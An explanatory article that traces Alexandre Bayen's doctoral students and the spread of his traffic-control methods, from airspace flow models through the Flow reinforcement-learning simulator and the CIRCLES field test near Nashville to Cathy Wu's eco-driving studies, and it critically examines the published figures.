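# Alexandre Bayen's students and the spread of his methods

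## Bayen, his students and the two methods

Alexandre Bayen is a French engineer and control theorist at the University of California, Berkeley. Control theory is the study of how to steer a changing system, such as an aircraft or a stream of traffic, by measuring its behaviour and correcting it. Two lines of work connect Bayen with current research on machine learning. One uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, so that a few automated cars can smooth the flow of human-driven traffic around them. The other is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a way of computing the states from which a system may fail whatever its controller does. Bayen's former students took the first into their own research programmes. The second goes back to a 2005 paper that Bayen wrote with Ian Mitchell and Claire Tomlin, and it has spread largely as mathematics that anyone can use.

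### From airspace to highways

Bayen took an engineering degree in applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique in 1998 and a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford in 2004, according to CITRIS's *Alexandre Bayen*. (Bayen has directed CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, since January 2024, so its pages are more reliable for dates than for assessments of his work.) He was a visiting researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center from 2000 to 2003, spent 2004 at a French defence laboratory and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2005. Tomlin supervised his Stanford thesis, which Academic Tree's *Alexandre Bayen* lists as "Computational control of networks of dynamical systems", with the American national airspace as the application.

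In *Adjoint-Based Constrained Control of Eulerian Transportation Networks*, Bayen, Raffard and Tomlin described congested airspace with a road-traffic model, the Lighthill–Whitham–Richards equation. It treats vehicles as a fluid. The number in any stretch changes only by what flows in and out, and the flow depends on how crowded the stretch is. "Eulerian" means that the model describes traffic in fixed stretches of space instead of following individual aircraft. Linear numerical schemes performed poorly on these equations, so the researchers could not use linear optimization to control the network. They used an adjoint method instead, which finds by one backward calculation how a small change in each control would alter the outcome.

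At Berkeley, Bayen and his student Dengfeng Sun worked with a simpler version. It divides each air route into cells one minute of flying time long, about eight to nine nautical miles, according to Bayen's 2007 slides, which the aviation research consortium NEXTOR (2019) put online. The state of the system is the number of aircraft in each cell, and joining the routes gives a large but sparse linear system for a whole control centre some 650 nautical miles across. Counting aircraft this way loses information, as the slides also show. On one route the travel times had two peaks, possibly because some flights were descending to the Bay Area while others were only passing by.

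Bayen then returned to road traffic with the same mathematics. He told CITRIS that soon after arriving at Berkeley he saw how his "previous knowledge in nonlinear hyperbolic partial differential equations" could serve mobile sensing. This led to Mobile Millennium, launched in 2008 with Nokia, the map company Navteq and the federal and Californian transport departments, which estimated traffic in real time from phones and in-car navigation systems. Only some cars carried such a device, so the project combined their reports with a flow model that estimated the traffic between them, a technique called data assimilation. The classical model tracks density, but phones report speed. In a 2010 paper, Daniel Work, Sebastien Blandin, Bayen and others rewrote the model in terms of velocity so that the phones' reports could correct it directly.

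Mobile Millennium had turned cars, which had previously been counted, into instruments for measuring traffic. The next step was to have them act on the traffic as well. That idea underlies CIRCLES, a consortium whose full name includes "Lagrangian", the engineers' term for following a moving particle instead of watching a fixed place. CIRCLES was preceded by Flow, software that joined deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) to traffic simulators. Bayen credits the publicity and funding that followed Mobile Millennium with making the move to self-driving vehicles possible. He was recalling this as a director, in the announcement of his own appointment, and his account may make the path look straighter than it was. But the work itself shows a technical continuity, from fluid models of traffic to sensors that move with it and then to controllers that also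 move with it.

### The students

The earlier students mostly date from the estimation years. According to CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, Sun held a visiting post at NASA Ames throughout the doctorate. Purdue University's *Dengfeng Sun*, an early profile, shows Sun still working on air traffic flow management. Daniel Work was at Nokia's research centre in Palo Alto from 2007 to 2009, during the years of Mobile Millennium. Vanderbilt University's *Daniel Work* credits him and his collaborators with the first experiment, in 2015, to eliminate "phantom" traffic jams by controlling a small fraction of the vehicles. MaRDI's *List of research outcomes* shows that Blandin continued to publish on traffic models until at least 2016, and Patent Leaderboard's *Sebastien Blandin* lists twelve IBM patents from Singapore. The most recent, on privacy in collaborative AI, dates from 2023,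 so Blandin's present employer is uncertain.

Aude Hofleitner moved furthest from transport research. Hofleitner's student page, *Aude Hofleitner*, names two professors on the Mobile Millennium work, Bayen and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. By 2017 Hofleitner was studying how people's online and offline identities connect, according to *The value of diversity in data science research* (Hofleitner, 2017), a post on Facebook's research blog. The Org, a third-party company directory, now lists Hofleitner as a director at Meta on its page *Aude Hofleitner*. Samitha Samaranayake stayed in transport research, and ScholarLink's *Dr. Samitha Samaranayake* describes work at Cornell on systems that combine public transit with ride-sharing.

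Among Bayen's students, learned control begins with Cathy Wu and Eugene Vinitsky. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Cathy Wu* lists Bayen as the only adviser of her 2018 thesis on learning and optimization for mixed autonomy, and her own page, *Cathy Wu*, places her at MIT. Vinitsky took a doctorate in control and reinforcement learning with Bayen, according to NYU's *Eugene Vinitsky*, and was still a student in August 2021, when the TalkRL podcast episode *Eugene Vinitsky* (2021) came out. The CIRCLES contributor list describes Kathy Jang and Nathan Lichtlé as Berkeley doctoral students, but it is undated and names no advisers, and both may have graduated since.

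| Name | Doctorate | Subject as a doctoral student | Latest known post | Source for the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengfeng Sun | 2008 | Air traffic flow models | Professor of aeronautics and astronautics, Purdue | CERIAS |
| Daniel Work | 2010 | Road traffic estimation from vehicle data | Professor of civil and environmental engineering, Vanderbilt | Vanderbilt University |
| Sebastien Blandin | 2012 | Traffic flow models and data assimilation | IBM, Singapore (patents to 2023) | Patent Leaderboard |
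| Aude Hofleitner | 2013 | Traffic estimation from GPS, with Bayen and Abbeel | Director, Meta | The Org |
| Samitha Samaranayake | 2014 | Transport networks (present field) | Associate professor, Cornell | ScholarLink |
| Cathy Wu | 2018 | Learning and optimization for mixed autonomy | Class of 1954 Career Development Professor, MIT | Wu |
| Eugene Vinitsky | After August 2021 | Multi-agent reinforcement learning for transport | Assistant professor, NYU | NYU |
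| Kathy Jang | Student when listed | Mixed-autonomy traffic, in CIRCLES | Doctoral candidate, Berkeley | CIRCLES |
| Nathan Lichtlé | Student when listed | Mixed-autonomy traffic, in CIRCLES | Doctoral student, Berkeley | CIRCLES |

Five of the nine had finished by 2014, before the group took up deep reinforcement learning. Their careers are evidence of Bayen's influence as a teacher of traffic modelling, but not of the spread of learned control.

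Academic family trees can mislead in a similar way on a larger scale. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Claire Jennifer Tomlin* credits Bayen with 45 of Tomlin's 60 academic descendants (students, their students and so on). That share is weak evidence that his branch dominates the lineage, because the database depends on what people submit. It lists no students for Wu, for instance, while Wu's *Research Group* lists three who completed doctorates in 2024 and 2025.

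### Learning a controller and proving one safe

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that turns what the controller observes into an action. For an automated car, the observation might be its own speed, the gap to the car in front and that car's speed. The action is to speed up or slow down by some amount. The reward might be the average speed of all the vehicles on the road, less a penalty for hard braking.

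At first the policy drives more or less at random. A simulator runs many short episodes, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Engineers write the reward and the simulator but not the driving rule itself, and a mistake in the reward or the simulator can end up in the policy.

Bayen's group applied this to mixed autonomy, where only some vehicles are automated. The share of automated vehicles is called the penetration rate. When it is low, the controller commands only a few cars and people drive the rest, which makes the problem both hard and worth solving. In dense traffic, when one driver brakes a little, the driver behind reacts late and brakes more. The resulting slowdown, called a stop-and-go wave or phantom jam, travels backwards even though nothing blocks the road. An automated car that keeps some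 spare room ahead can slow gently instead of stopping, which weakens the wave for the drivers behind it. CITRIS's *Networks and Distributed Systems* describes closed-course tests in which automated vehicles reduced such jams, and presents CIRCLES as the attempt to do the same on real highways.

If a policy completes 1,000 independent simulated drives without a crash, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its crash rate in the simulator is below about 3 in 1,000. This result carries over to the road only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, and a policy trained against simulated drivers may have learned to rely on habits that real drivers lack. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't correct this mismatch.

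A guarantee proved from a model covers every case the model allows, so no one needs to simulate each one. For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 30 metres a second, and the rear car copies every change in the front car's speed exactly half a second later. In that half second, the rear car covers 15 metres at its old speed. If the gap at the start is more than 15 metres, the cars cannot collide, however the front driver brakes.

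It does so only under its assumptions, though. If the rear car is on ice and can no longer copy the braking, the conclusion no longer follows. In control theory, a disturbance is an input that the controller does not choose, such as wind, model error or another driver's moves. A typical safety theorem assumes a limit on how bad disturbances can get. A higher limit covers more of what happens on roads but forces the car to hang back so far that it may obstruct the traffic it should be helping, while a lower limit permits useful driving but leaves more real situations outside the proof.

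Proofs can also concern performance rather than collisions. In *Distributed Feedback Control for an Eulerian Model of the National Airspace System*, Le Ny and Hamsa Balakrishnan, who was also a doctoral student of Tomlin's, developed control techniques that guarantee small queues of aircraft in each sector of the airspace. Queue size is a sign of the human controllers' workload. Here too, the guarantee applies to the modelled flows. A proof covers cases that nobody tried, but proofs and simulations can both rest on a wrong model, and tests on real roads are the main way to address that problem.

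### Four kinds of influence

Bayen's "influence" on this work can mean advising, co-authorship, or the reuse of software, a theorem or an algorithm, and the evidence for each is different.

Advising is the easiest link to document but the weakest evidence that ideas were passed on. George Netscher, whom Bayen advised together with the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell, founded a company whose cameras detect falls among dementia patients, which is unrelated to traffic or reachability. Vinitsky spent parts of the doctorate at Apple, Tesla, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, any of which may have shaped Vinitsky's later work. Influence can also run from student to teacher. Work was a professor at the University of Illinois at the time of his 2015 experiment, and CIRCLES set out to extend results of that sort to the highway, with Bayen as principal investigator and Work as a co-principal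 investigator.

The TalkRL episode's reading list includes a 2018 paper on decongesting bottlenecks by Vinitsky, Wu, Bayen and two others, and another on mixed-autonomy traffic by Vinitsky, Lichtlé, Kanaad Parvate and Bayen. It also includes a paper on how learning agents acquire social norms, which Vinitsky wrote with five co-authors, none of them Bayen. The traffic work was therefore joint, while the interest in social behaviour among learning agents had a source outside the Berkeley group even before Vinitsky graduated. However, author lists don't show who had which idea, and a laboratory head's name often appears on papers for which students did the daily work.

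Software can spread to people who have never met its makers. Experiments that ran on Flow's code are better evidence of its spread than citations, since many papers cite tools they do not use. The students who wrote and maintained Flow deserve much of the credit for this reuse.

A theorem or an algorithm can spread without a personal connection or a shared program. For example, a researcher can take the equation from the 2005 reachability paper, write new code and apply it to a robot that Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin did not have in mind. The three share the credit, and some also belongs to the earlier mathematics they used. Citations are again a poor measure of influence, because researchers often cite a well-known paper as background. A later method depends on the 2005 paper if it computes the set of unsafe states the same way, or if its safety proof would fail without the paper's result.

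## Learned traffic control, from the Flow simulator to Interstate 24

In *Flow* (2017), Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, including Vinitsky and Bayen, set out to study mixed autonomy. Engineers usually describe car-following, lane changes and junctions with different kinds of mathematics, which makes it hard to design one controller for all of them. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator that can be run many times, so the researchers could concentrate on describing the traffic instead of solving the equations.

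Flow splits that description into parts that a user can swap. One part is the road layout, which can be a simple ring or a piece of San Francisco taken from an online map. Other parts specify the vehicles, what each controller can observe, how each one drives, the traffic rules, the quantities that make up the reward and the starting positions. Flow passes all this to SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each vehicle separately, and connects SUMO to RLlib, a library of learning algorithms. Learning is optional, so a user can put a hand-designed controller in the same car on the same road and compare it with a learned one.

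### One learned driver on a ring road

The main test was a single-lane ring. In an experiment by Yuki Sugiyama and others, 22 people drove round a 230-metre circle, and stop-and-go waves appeared. In Work's experiment with real cars, one automated car with a hand-designed controller had already removed such waves. Wu and colleagues wanted to see whether a learned policy could do the same in simulation.

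Of their 22 simulated cars, 21 followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the difference in speed from the car in front. The researchers added some random noise. The automated car followed the same formula for the first 75 seconds so that a wave could form, and then the policy drove it for 225 seconds. The policy received only the car's speed, its distance from the car in front and the difference between their speeds. The researchers trained two networks. One had two layers of three neurons each, with fewer than 30 adjustable numbers in total, and the other could also store information about earlier moments. The reward combined the average speed of all 22 cars with a penalty on acceleration. Training took six hours on three processors.

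On a 260-metre ring, each car has 11.8 metres of road and occupies 5 of them, which leaves a gap of 6.8 metres. At a steady speed, the simulated drivers keep a gap of 2 metres plus the distance they cover in one second. If everyone drives evenly, the speed is therefore about 4.8 metres a second, and waves lower the average.

Both learned policies came close to that speed. FollowerStopper, a controller from the real-car experiment, steadied the ring at only 4.15 metres a second. The researchers had to set that speed by hand, and at higher settings the controller often failed to remove the waves. A second hand-designed controller did reasonably well at 260 metres, the length its settings suited, but on more crowded rings it was little better than a simulated human driver. The researchers trained the policies on rings of 220 to 270 metres and tested them on rings of 210 to 290 metres. The policies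 stayed near the best possible speed throughout, even in traffic denser or lighter than any in training.

This is good evidence that the policies can handle more than one traffic density. It is much weaker evidence that they would work among real drivers, because the other 21 cars followed the same formula in training and testing. The policies also left larger gaps than the hand-designed controllers did. That did no harm on a single lane, but Wu and colleagues point out that smaller gaps would discourage drivers from cutting in on a road with more lanes.

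The abstract reports a gain of at least 40 per cent in average speed "in all cases", with only 5 to 10 per cent of cars automated, but the paper's own table includes much smaller gains. One automated car among 14 raised the average speed by 57 per cent on a figure-eight road, where cars must cross each other's path. On a single-lane ring, the gain was 4 per cent with three automated cars among 22 and 27 per cent with eleven among 22. On a two-lane ring, it was 6 per cent with six among 44. The baselines may explain some of the difference. The 6 per cent matches a comparison of 3.66 metres a second with 3.45, the speed of perfectly even flow, which is harder to beat than stop-and-go traffic. I read the 40 per cent as a gain over simulated jams in some of the settings.

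### Training on recorded highway driving

A ring is a poor model of a highway, and a full simulation of a busy highway is slow to run and hard to tune. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), again including Vinitsky and Bayen, used recorded drives instead. The team had driven an instrumented car along Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, and logged its speed many times a second. In the simulation, a lead car repeats one of these drives exactly, followed by an automated car and then 24 simulated human drivers.

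The braking at the front is therefore real, but the researchers simulated the reactions behind it, again using the Intelligent Driver Model. Its settings make waves grow at speeds below 18 metres a second. This is qualitatively realistic, since human drivers do amplify waves, but the size of any simulated saving depends on how strongly the model amplifies them.

The policy received the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. It also received target speeds for its own position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and one kilometre ahead. These came from a "speed planner", a program that smooths commercial traffic data about three minutes old. The policy's output was an acceleration. At each step, the reward was:

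reward = − 0.06 × (average fuel use of the 25 cars) − 0.02 × (acceleration)² − 0.6 (if the gap is outside its limits) − 0.005 × (gap ÷ speed)

The goal is to save fuel, but a car can do that by stopping or dropping far behind. The third term discourages gaps that are too short or too long. The fourth discourages large gaps even within those limits, though the researchers switched it off at very low speeds and short distances. The acceleration term makes the ride more comfortable and tends to save fuel.

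For training, the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the network in small steps towards actions that did better than expected. A second network estimates the expected result. Because this network is used only in training, the researchers could give it information that a car on the road would not have, such as the fuel used so far. They trained on four drives with many waves and tested on six others, with 200 cars behind the leader.

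Lichtlé and colleagues report fuel savings of over 15 per cent when 4 per cent of the cars are automated. That figure comes from the test drive with the most stop-and-go waves. When the simulation allowed lane changes, miles per gallon rose by 15.4 per cent on this drive and by 6 to 9 per cent on the other five. A 15.4 per cent rise in miles per gallon means about 13 per cent less fuel. Without lane changes, the rise on the same drive was 20 per cent, or about 17 per cent less fuel, so the claim of savings over 15 per cent holds in the simpler simulation.

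But with lane changes, throughput (the number of cars passing a point in a given time) fell by 5 per cent on the drive with the most waves. Larger gaps absorb more braking but leave more of the road empty. On a highway already at capacity, the lost throughput could lengthen the queue further back, and a simulation of 200 cars would not include the fuel burnt there.

### The fail-safe wrapper

The reward discourages dangerous gaps but cannot rule them out, so the researchers wrapped the policy in a hand-written fail-safe rule. The rule uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the car is closing it. This time is infinite when two cars drive at the same speed, however close they are, so for this calculation the rule increases the automated car's speed by about 13 per cent and adds 1 metre a second. If the adjusted time to collision falls to 6 seconds or less,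 the rule overrides the policy and brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

For example, if both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, the rule treats the automated car as if it were doing 35, which gives a closing speed of 5 metres a second. At that speed the gap would shrink by 30 metres in six seconds, so the wrapper brakes whenever the gap is 30 metres or less. Another rule makes the car accelerate when the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer.

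The researchers chose these numbers by judgement, and they do not prevent every crash. From 30 metres a second, a car braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 150 metres to stop. If the car in front brakes twice as hard, it stops in 75 metres, so a gap of 30 metres is too short. At that speed and gap, the rule prevents a crash only if the front car brakes no harder than 3.75 metres per second squared, and emergency braking on a dry road can be about twice that. Lichtlé and colleagues added another explicit safety wrapper when they put the controller on a real car. Computed safety filters, which grew out of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, derive such thresholds from a model rather than from judgement.

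### One hundred cars near Nashville

Bayen, Work, Benedetto Piccoli, Benjamin Seibold and Jonathan Sprinkle formed the CIRCLES consortium in 2019. In November 2022 it put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system worked.

The control system had two layers. The upper layer, the speed planner, ran on a central server. About once a minute it took in commercial data on average speeds, estimated how traffic had changed since the data were collected, and corrected the estimate with the speeds that the test cars reported every second. It then set each car's target speed to the average speed over the stretch of road ahead. A car approaching a jam therefore got a target below the speed of the traffic around it and could start slowing early. Where the planner detected a standing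 bottleneck, a component trained by reinforcement learning added a slower zone before it.

The lower layer ran on the cars. In 97 of the 100, it was a policy trained with PPO, different from the acceleration controller that Lichtlé and colleagues tested in simulation. This policy set only the speed and following gap on the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which did the accelerating and braking. A small computer in each car applied these settings by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The policy received the car's speed, the planner's target, the current cruise settings and a yes-or-no signal for whether there was a vehicle ahead, but not the distance to that vehicle.

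A further rule kept the speed setting between 15 miles an hour below and 5 above the car's recent average speed, and always between 20 and 73 miles an hour. Because the manufacturer's system still handled emergencies and cars cutting in, a test on public roads was much easier to run safely. The policy therefore had a fairly small job, and a successful test would show that a learned policy can choose useful cruise settings, but not that it can drive.

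The team chose this combination by simulation. They tested two versions of the planner and twelve on-car controllers, five learned and seven hand-designed, in traffic waves, at a bottleneck and in free-flowing traffic. They compared fuel economy, throughput and average speed.

Along about four miles of highway, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle, including those outside the experiment. The positions and speeds are therefore measurements, apart from some smoothing and joining of broken tracks. But the researchers calculated the fuel figures from each vehicle's motion and the slope of the road, using models fitted to a detailed vehicle simulator.

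More than 150 hired drivers took turns driving the cars. They had instructions to switch the controller on whenever they were in their assigned lanes, but the controllers were active only 38 per cent of the time on 16 November and 78 per cent on 17 November. Lee and colleagues attributed the improvement to more comfortable drivers and more reliable communication. The team had expected the test cars to make up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic. Multiplying that by the share of time the controllers were active gives an effective penetration rate of perhaps 0.4 to 1.1 per cent on the first day and 0.8 to 2.3 per cent on the second, well below the 4 per cent in the simulations.

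The waves did not disappear, and the researchers had not expected them to, but some of their observations suggest that the active cars may have helped. On 16 November, one wave shrank as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive ones did, and shrank again when several active cars arrived. A patch of high fuel use later that morning coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were all off. The next day, there was no such group and no similarly large patch.

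These observations are weak evidence that the controllers helped. Traffic differs from day to day in many ways, and nobody assigned the controllers to be on or off at random. Bad traffic may also have made the controllers inactive, because hard braking ahead or a close cut-in can switch off adaptive cruise control. Lee and colleagues call their results first findings and give no overall fuel saving for the test.

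*IEEE Control Systems* published *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* in February 2025. By then its authors' affiliations included Waymo, Google, Meta and Amazon, so some of the people behind the test had moved to industry, though they did not necessarily take the method with them. A companion article, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, covers the planning and the lessons learned, and uses a traffic simulation for evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtle and colleagues, 2025) covers the learned controller separately. Vinitsky is third of its 13 authors and Bayen is last, with Work, Piccoli, Seibold and Sprinkle in between. The author list fits a joint effort better than a Berkeley method that others adopted.

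### The car that ran a formula

The clearest measurement from the road comes from a car that used no learned policy. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on a Toyota RAV4 that drove as one of the 100 cars in the rush hour of 16 November. Its controller applies the lowest of three accelerations: one that keeps the car safe, one that brings it towards a target speed and one based on what the car in front is expected to do.

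The safe acceleration comes from a formula for the highest safe speed:

v_safe = √( 2b × ( h − s₀ + v_lead² ÷ 2b_lead ) )

Here *b* is the automated car's maximum braking rate, *b_lead* is the same for the car in front, *h* is the gap between them, *s₀* is a safety margin and *v_lead* is the front car's speed. The formula follows from the condition that the automated car can stop in time if its stopping distance is no more than *h* − *s₀* plus the front car's stopping distance.

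In the earlier example, both cars travel at 30 metres a second with a 30-metre gap, and the front car can brake at 6 metres per second squared but the rear car only at 3. Even with no safety margin, the formula gives a highest safe speed of about 25 metres a second, so the rear car is already going too fast. The formula covers every way the front driver might brake, up to the assumed limit. Hayat and colleagues can therefore cite a theorem that the car will not collide, provided that it starts at a safe speed and nobody makes an unsafe lane change. The formula also requires the front car's position. The sensor lost track of that car several times during the experiment, and the team had to add a rule for estimating the gap until the signal returned.

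Hayat and colleagues measured the effect by speed variance, which is high when cars repeatedly speed up and slow down. In the wave they analysed, the variance among cars up to 400 metres behind the RAV4 was 52 per cent lower than among cars up to 1,400 metres in front of it. The time-space plots show the RAV4 driving steadily through a stretch where the cars ahead were stopping and starting. The same wave continued in a lane without an automated car.

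The paper's introduction gives the reduction in variance as 50 per cent over 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but this conflicts with the paper's table. There, the reduction is 52 per cent over 600 metres and 22 per cent over 1,000 metres, while over 1,400 metres the variance is 5 per cent higher than in front of the car. Oscillations had reappeared after about 600 metres. If each car in dense traffic takes up about 20 metres of road, 600 metres holds 30 cars, so keeping a lane smooth would require about one automated car in 30, evenly spaced. That is slightly above the top of the range that CIRCLES expected for the whole test.

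The result also comes from a single wave in one lane on one morning. The controller could not engage below 20 miles an hour, and when it dropped out in slow traffic, the driver followed its commands by hand with help from a researcher in the passenger seat, so a person may have done some of the driving. Even so, the comparison is more careful than any that Lee and colleagues offer for the learned policy. It supports the idea that one car can calm the traffic behind it, but doesn't show that the car needs reinforcement learning to do so.

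### Learned speed limits on the same highway

Work's group at Vanderbilt has since used learned control on Interstate 24 without needing automated cars. It deployed multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learning controllers act in the same environment, to set speed limits that vary with traffic. The system checks the policy's output against rules, much as the CIRCLES cars limited the speeds their policy could choose. A speed limit can reach every driver instead of one in fifty, but it works only to the extent that drivers obey it.

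Bayen's part in this is indirect. Work earned his doctorate before the Berkeley group took up learned control, so Bayen's influence more likely came through the years of collaboration in CIRCLES.

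## The research programmes of Cathy Wu and Eugene Vinitsky

Wu and Vinitsky both worked on Flow as students, and both still train controllers with PPO. Wu has kept Flow's aim of improving traffic as a whole by automating some of the cars, and studies whether the benefits hold across thousands of different roads, whereas Vinitsky has largely stopped working on traffic flow. He studies how a policy can learn to drive individual cars by practising with copies of itself, and whether people could share a road with the cars it drives.

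### Eco-driving in three cities

Flow's experiments used one road layout at a time. At MIT, Wu turned to eco-driving at traffic lights, in which cars adjust their speed so that they stop less and accelerate more gently. Earlier studies, mostly of one or a few intersections, had reported savings of 2 to 56 per cent. The Wu Lab's 2022 page on its Project Greenwave, *AI-driven Eco-driving for Tackling Climate Change*, lists large-scale assessments and real-world deployment among the project's goals.

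Much of the same team has since produced the assessment, with two co-authors from Utah's transport department. In *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) simulated about a million traffic scenarios at 6,110 intersections (6,011 according to the abstract) in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. They identified 33 factors that affect the savings, such as the slope of the road, the speed limit and the age of the vehicles. Even two values for each factor would make over eight billion combinations, so they simulated a representative set. They rebuilt the intersections in SUMO and again used the Intelligent Driver Model for the human drivers, this time fitted to real driving data. The US government's emissions model takes about three minutes per scenario, so they trained neural networks to imitate it.

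The policy receives the car's speed, its distance from the light, the time until the light changes and the speeds and distances of nearby cars. It also receives a description of the intersection, including the number of lanes, the speed limit and the penetration rate. It outputs an acceleration, while SUMO's ordinary rules handle lane changes. The reward rises with the car's speed, falls with its carbon dioxide emissions and includes a penalty for nearly standing still.

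Because a single policy for every intersection would have been hard to train, the researchers sorted the scenarios into 28 groups by number of lanes, number of signal phases and penetration rate. They trained two policies for each group, one with a heavier penalty for standing still. For each scenario, they tried every policy trained for its penetration rate and kept the one with the lowest emissions that met three conditions. The intersection had to let through at least as many cars as before, the next intersection had to have room for any extra cars, and waiting times at the previous intersection could not rise. If no policy met the conditions, they left the scenario to human drivers and counted its saving as zero.

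When every car was eco-driving, emissions at the intersections fell by 11 to 22 per cent, depending on the city. With one car in ten eco-driving, the saving was 25 to 50 per cent of that, because drivers behind an eco-driving car also drive more smoothly. Atlanta benefited more than San Francisco, possibly because it has higher speed limits and longer approaches to its lights.

About 70 per cent of the savings came from 20 per cent of the intersections, but most of the best intersections at low adoption were no longer among the best at high adoption. Eco-driving may need roadside transmitters that send cars the timing of the lights, and a city that installed them where they help most today could have them in the wrong places later.

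The researchers discarded every policy that reduced throughput, so their finding that eco-driving does not reduce it is less informative than it seems. They also chose the policy for each scenario after seeing how it performed there, while a real system would have to choose in advance. Jayawardana and colleagues consider their estimated savings a lower bound because better policies might save more, but this assumes real drivers would react like the simulated ones. In MIT's *Eco-driving measures could significantly reduce vehicle emissions* (2025), Wu warns that eco-driving cars could make human drivers behave unexpectedly, and that higher throughput could bring more drivers onto the roads, which would reduce the savings.

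The paper's national estimate is weaker than its city results. The researchers equate the savings with the total emissions of Israel (at 11 per cent) or Nigeria (at 22 per cent), assuming that three cities represent the whole country and that 51.9 per cent of American driving takes place at signalised intersections. To get the 51.9 per cent, they counted every mile driven on main and connecting roads, including rural ones, where a driver may go a long way without meeting a traffic light.

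### Why a policy fails at the next intersection

Suppose a light will turn green in 20 seconds. A car 200 metres away can approach at 10 metres a second and never stop. If the approach is only 50 metres long, the car would have to crawl at 2.5 metres a second to avoid stopping, which holds up the cars behind and may block the previous intersection. A policy that has learned to avoid stopping on long approaches can therefore make traffic worse on short ones. Training it on both does not always help, because changes to the neural network that improve its driving at one intersection can make it worse at another.

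Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) built *IntersectionZoo*, a public benchmark for this problem, from 16,334 intersections in ten American cities. They trained four standard algorithms with a third of the cars automated and compared the results with simulated human driving. Even when trained and tested in the same city, all four algorithms raised emissions or reduced throughput at many intersections. The two general-purpose algorithms, PPO and DDPG, did better than the two designed for several agents. But simulated human driving beat PPO and DDPG almost every time on combinations of conditions that they had not met in training. They also did poorly in Atlanta after training in Salt Lake City.

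These failures do not contradict the savings in the three-city study, where the researchers had many specialised policies and could fall back on human driving. IntersectionZoo instead tests whether one policy can cover a whole city.

If one policy is too few, training one for every variation is slow. Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, developed a compromise. Their method trains policies for a few variations and uses each one on similar variations without further training. For example, the variations might differ only in how long the light stays green. The method assumes that performance falls steadily with distance from the training conditions:

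expected performance at x′ = performance at x − θ × |x − x′|

Here *x* is the green time in training, *x′* is some other green time, and *θ* sets how quickly performance falls. A statistical model, the Gaussian process, estimates how well training would go at each untried green time and how uncertain that estimate is. The method then trains at the value with the largest potential average improvement over the policies it already has.

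The researchers tested this on 50 variations of an eco-driving task, changing one factor at a time. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| What varied | 50 separate policies | One policy for all | 15 policies, random choice | 15 policies, chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration rate | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Traffic inflow | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
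| Green time | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Fifteen policies did better than fifty because training sometimes goes badly. When it does, a policy trained for a similar intersection can outperform the one trained for the intersection itself. But random choice did nearly as well as the method, so most of the gain came from having several policies to choose from. The paper's headline figure of up to 43 times less training is relative to the two standard approaches, not random choice. The method also handles only one varying factor, while the three-city study identified 33.

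Bayen's contribution to this programme is fairly easy to trace. Wu's group still uses SUMO, RLlib, PPO and the idea that a few cars can influence the rest. IntersectionZoo also formulates its multi-agent problem the same way as *Unified automatic control of vehicular systems with reinforcement learning* (2022), by Yan, Kreidieh, Vinitsky, Bayen and Wu. The city-scale modelling and the work on choosing training tasks came from Wu and her students at MIT.

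Vindula Jayawardana, who led the eco-driving work, completed a doctorate in 2025 and moved to the Toyota Research Institute. Other graduates of the lab have gone to Anthropic and Microsoft Research. Weizi Li, a former postdoctoral researcher of Wu's now at the University of Tennessee, has stayed closer to the original subject. *Thinking While Driving* (2025) cites several of Li's papers on mixed traffic, including one on using multi-agent reinforcement learning to control intersections at large scale. Wu's lab has broadened its scope, and the two papers it announced in January 2026 were about vehicle routing.

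### From cooperative games to self-play

Vinitsky's work on learning among many agents began with Bayen. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), Yu, Velu, Vinitsky, Bayen and others found that PPO, with little tuning, often matched or beat "off-policy" algorithms, which reuse old experience, both in final score and in the amount of data it needed. Many researchers had expected PPO to need far more data when several agents learn together, because it learns from experience that its current policy has just produced and then discards it. The team tested PPO on four sets of cooperative games: simple moving particles, battles in StarCraft, simulated football and the card game Hanabi.

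This gave researchers a simple method to try before more complicated ones. But PPO was still not reliable everywhere, and its multi-agent version was one of the two weaker algorithms in IntersectionZoo.

Unlike players in a cooperative game, who share a goal, drivers have their own destinations and must coordinate with strangers on the way. Vinitsky's later work approaches this problem through self-play, in which a policy practises with copies of itself. The drivers around the policy improve as it does, and nobody has to record or program their behaviour.

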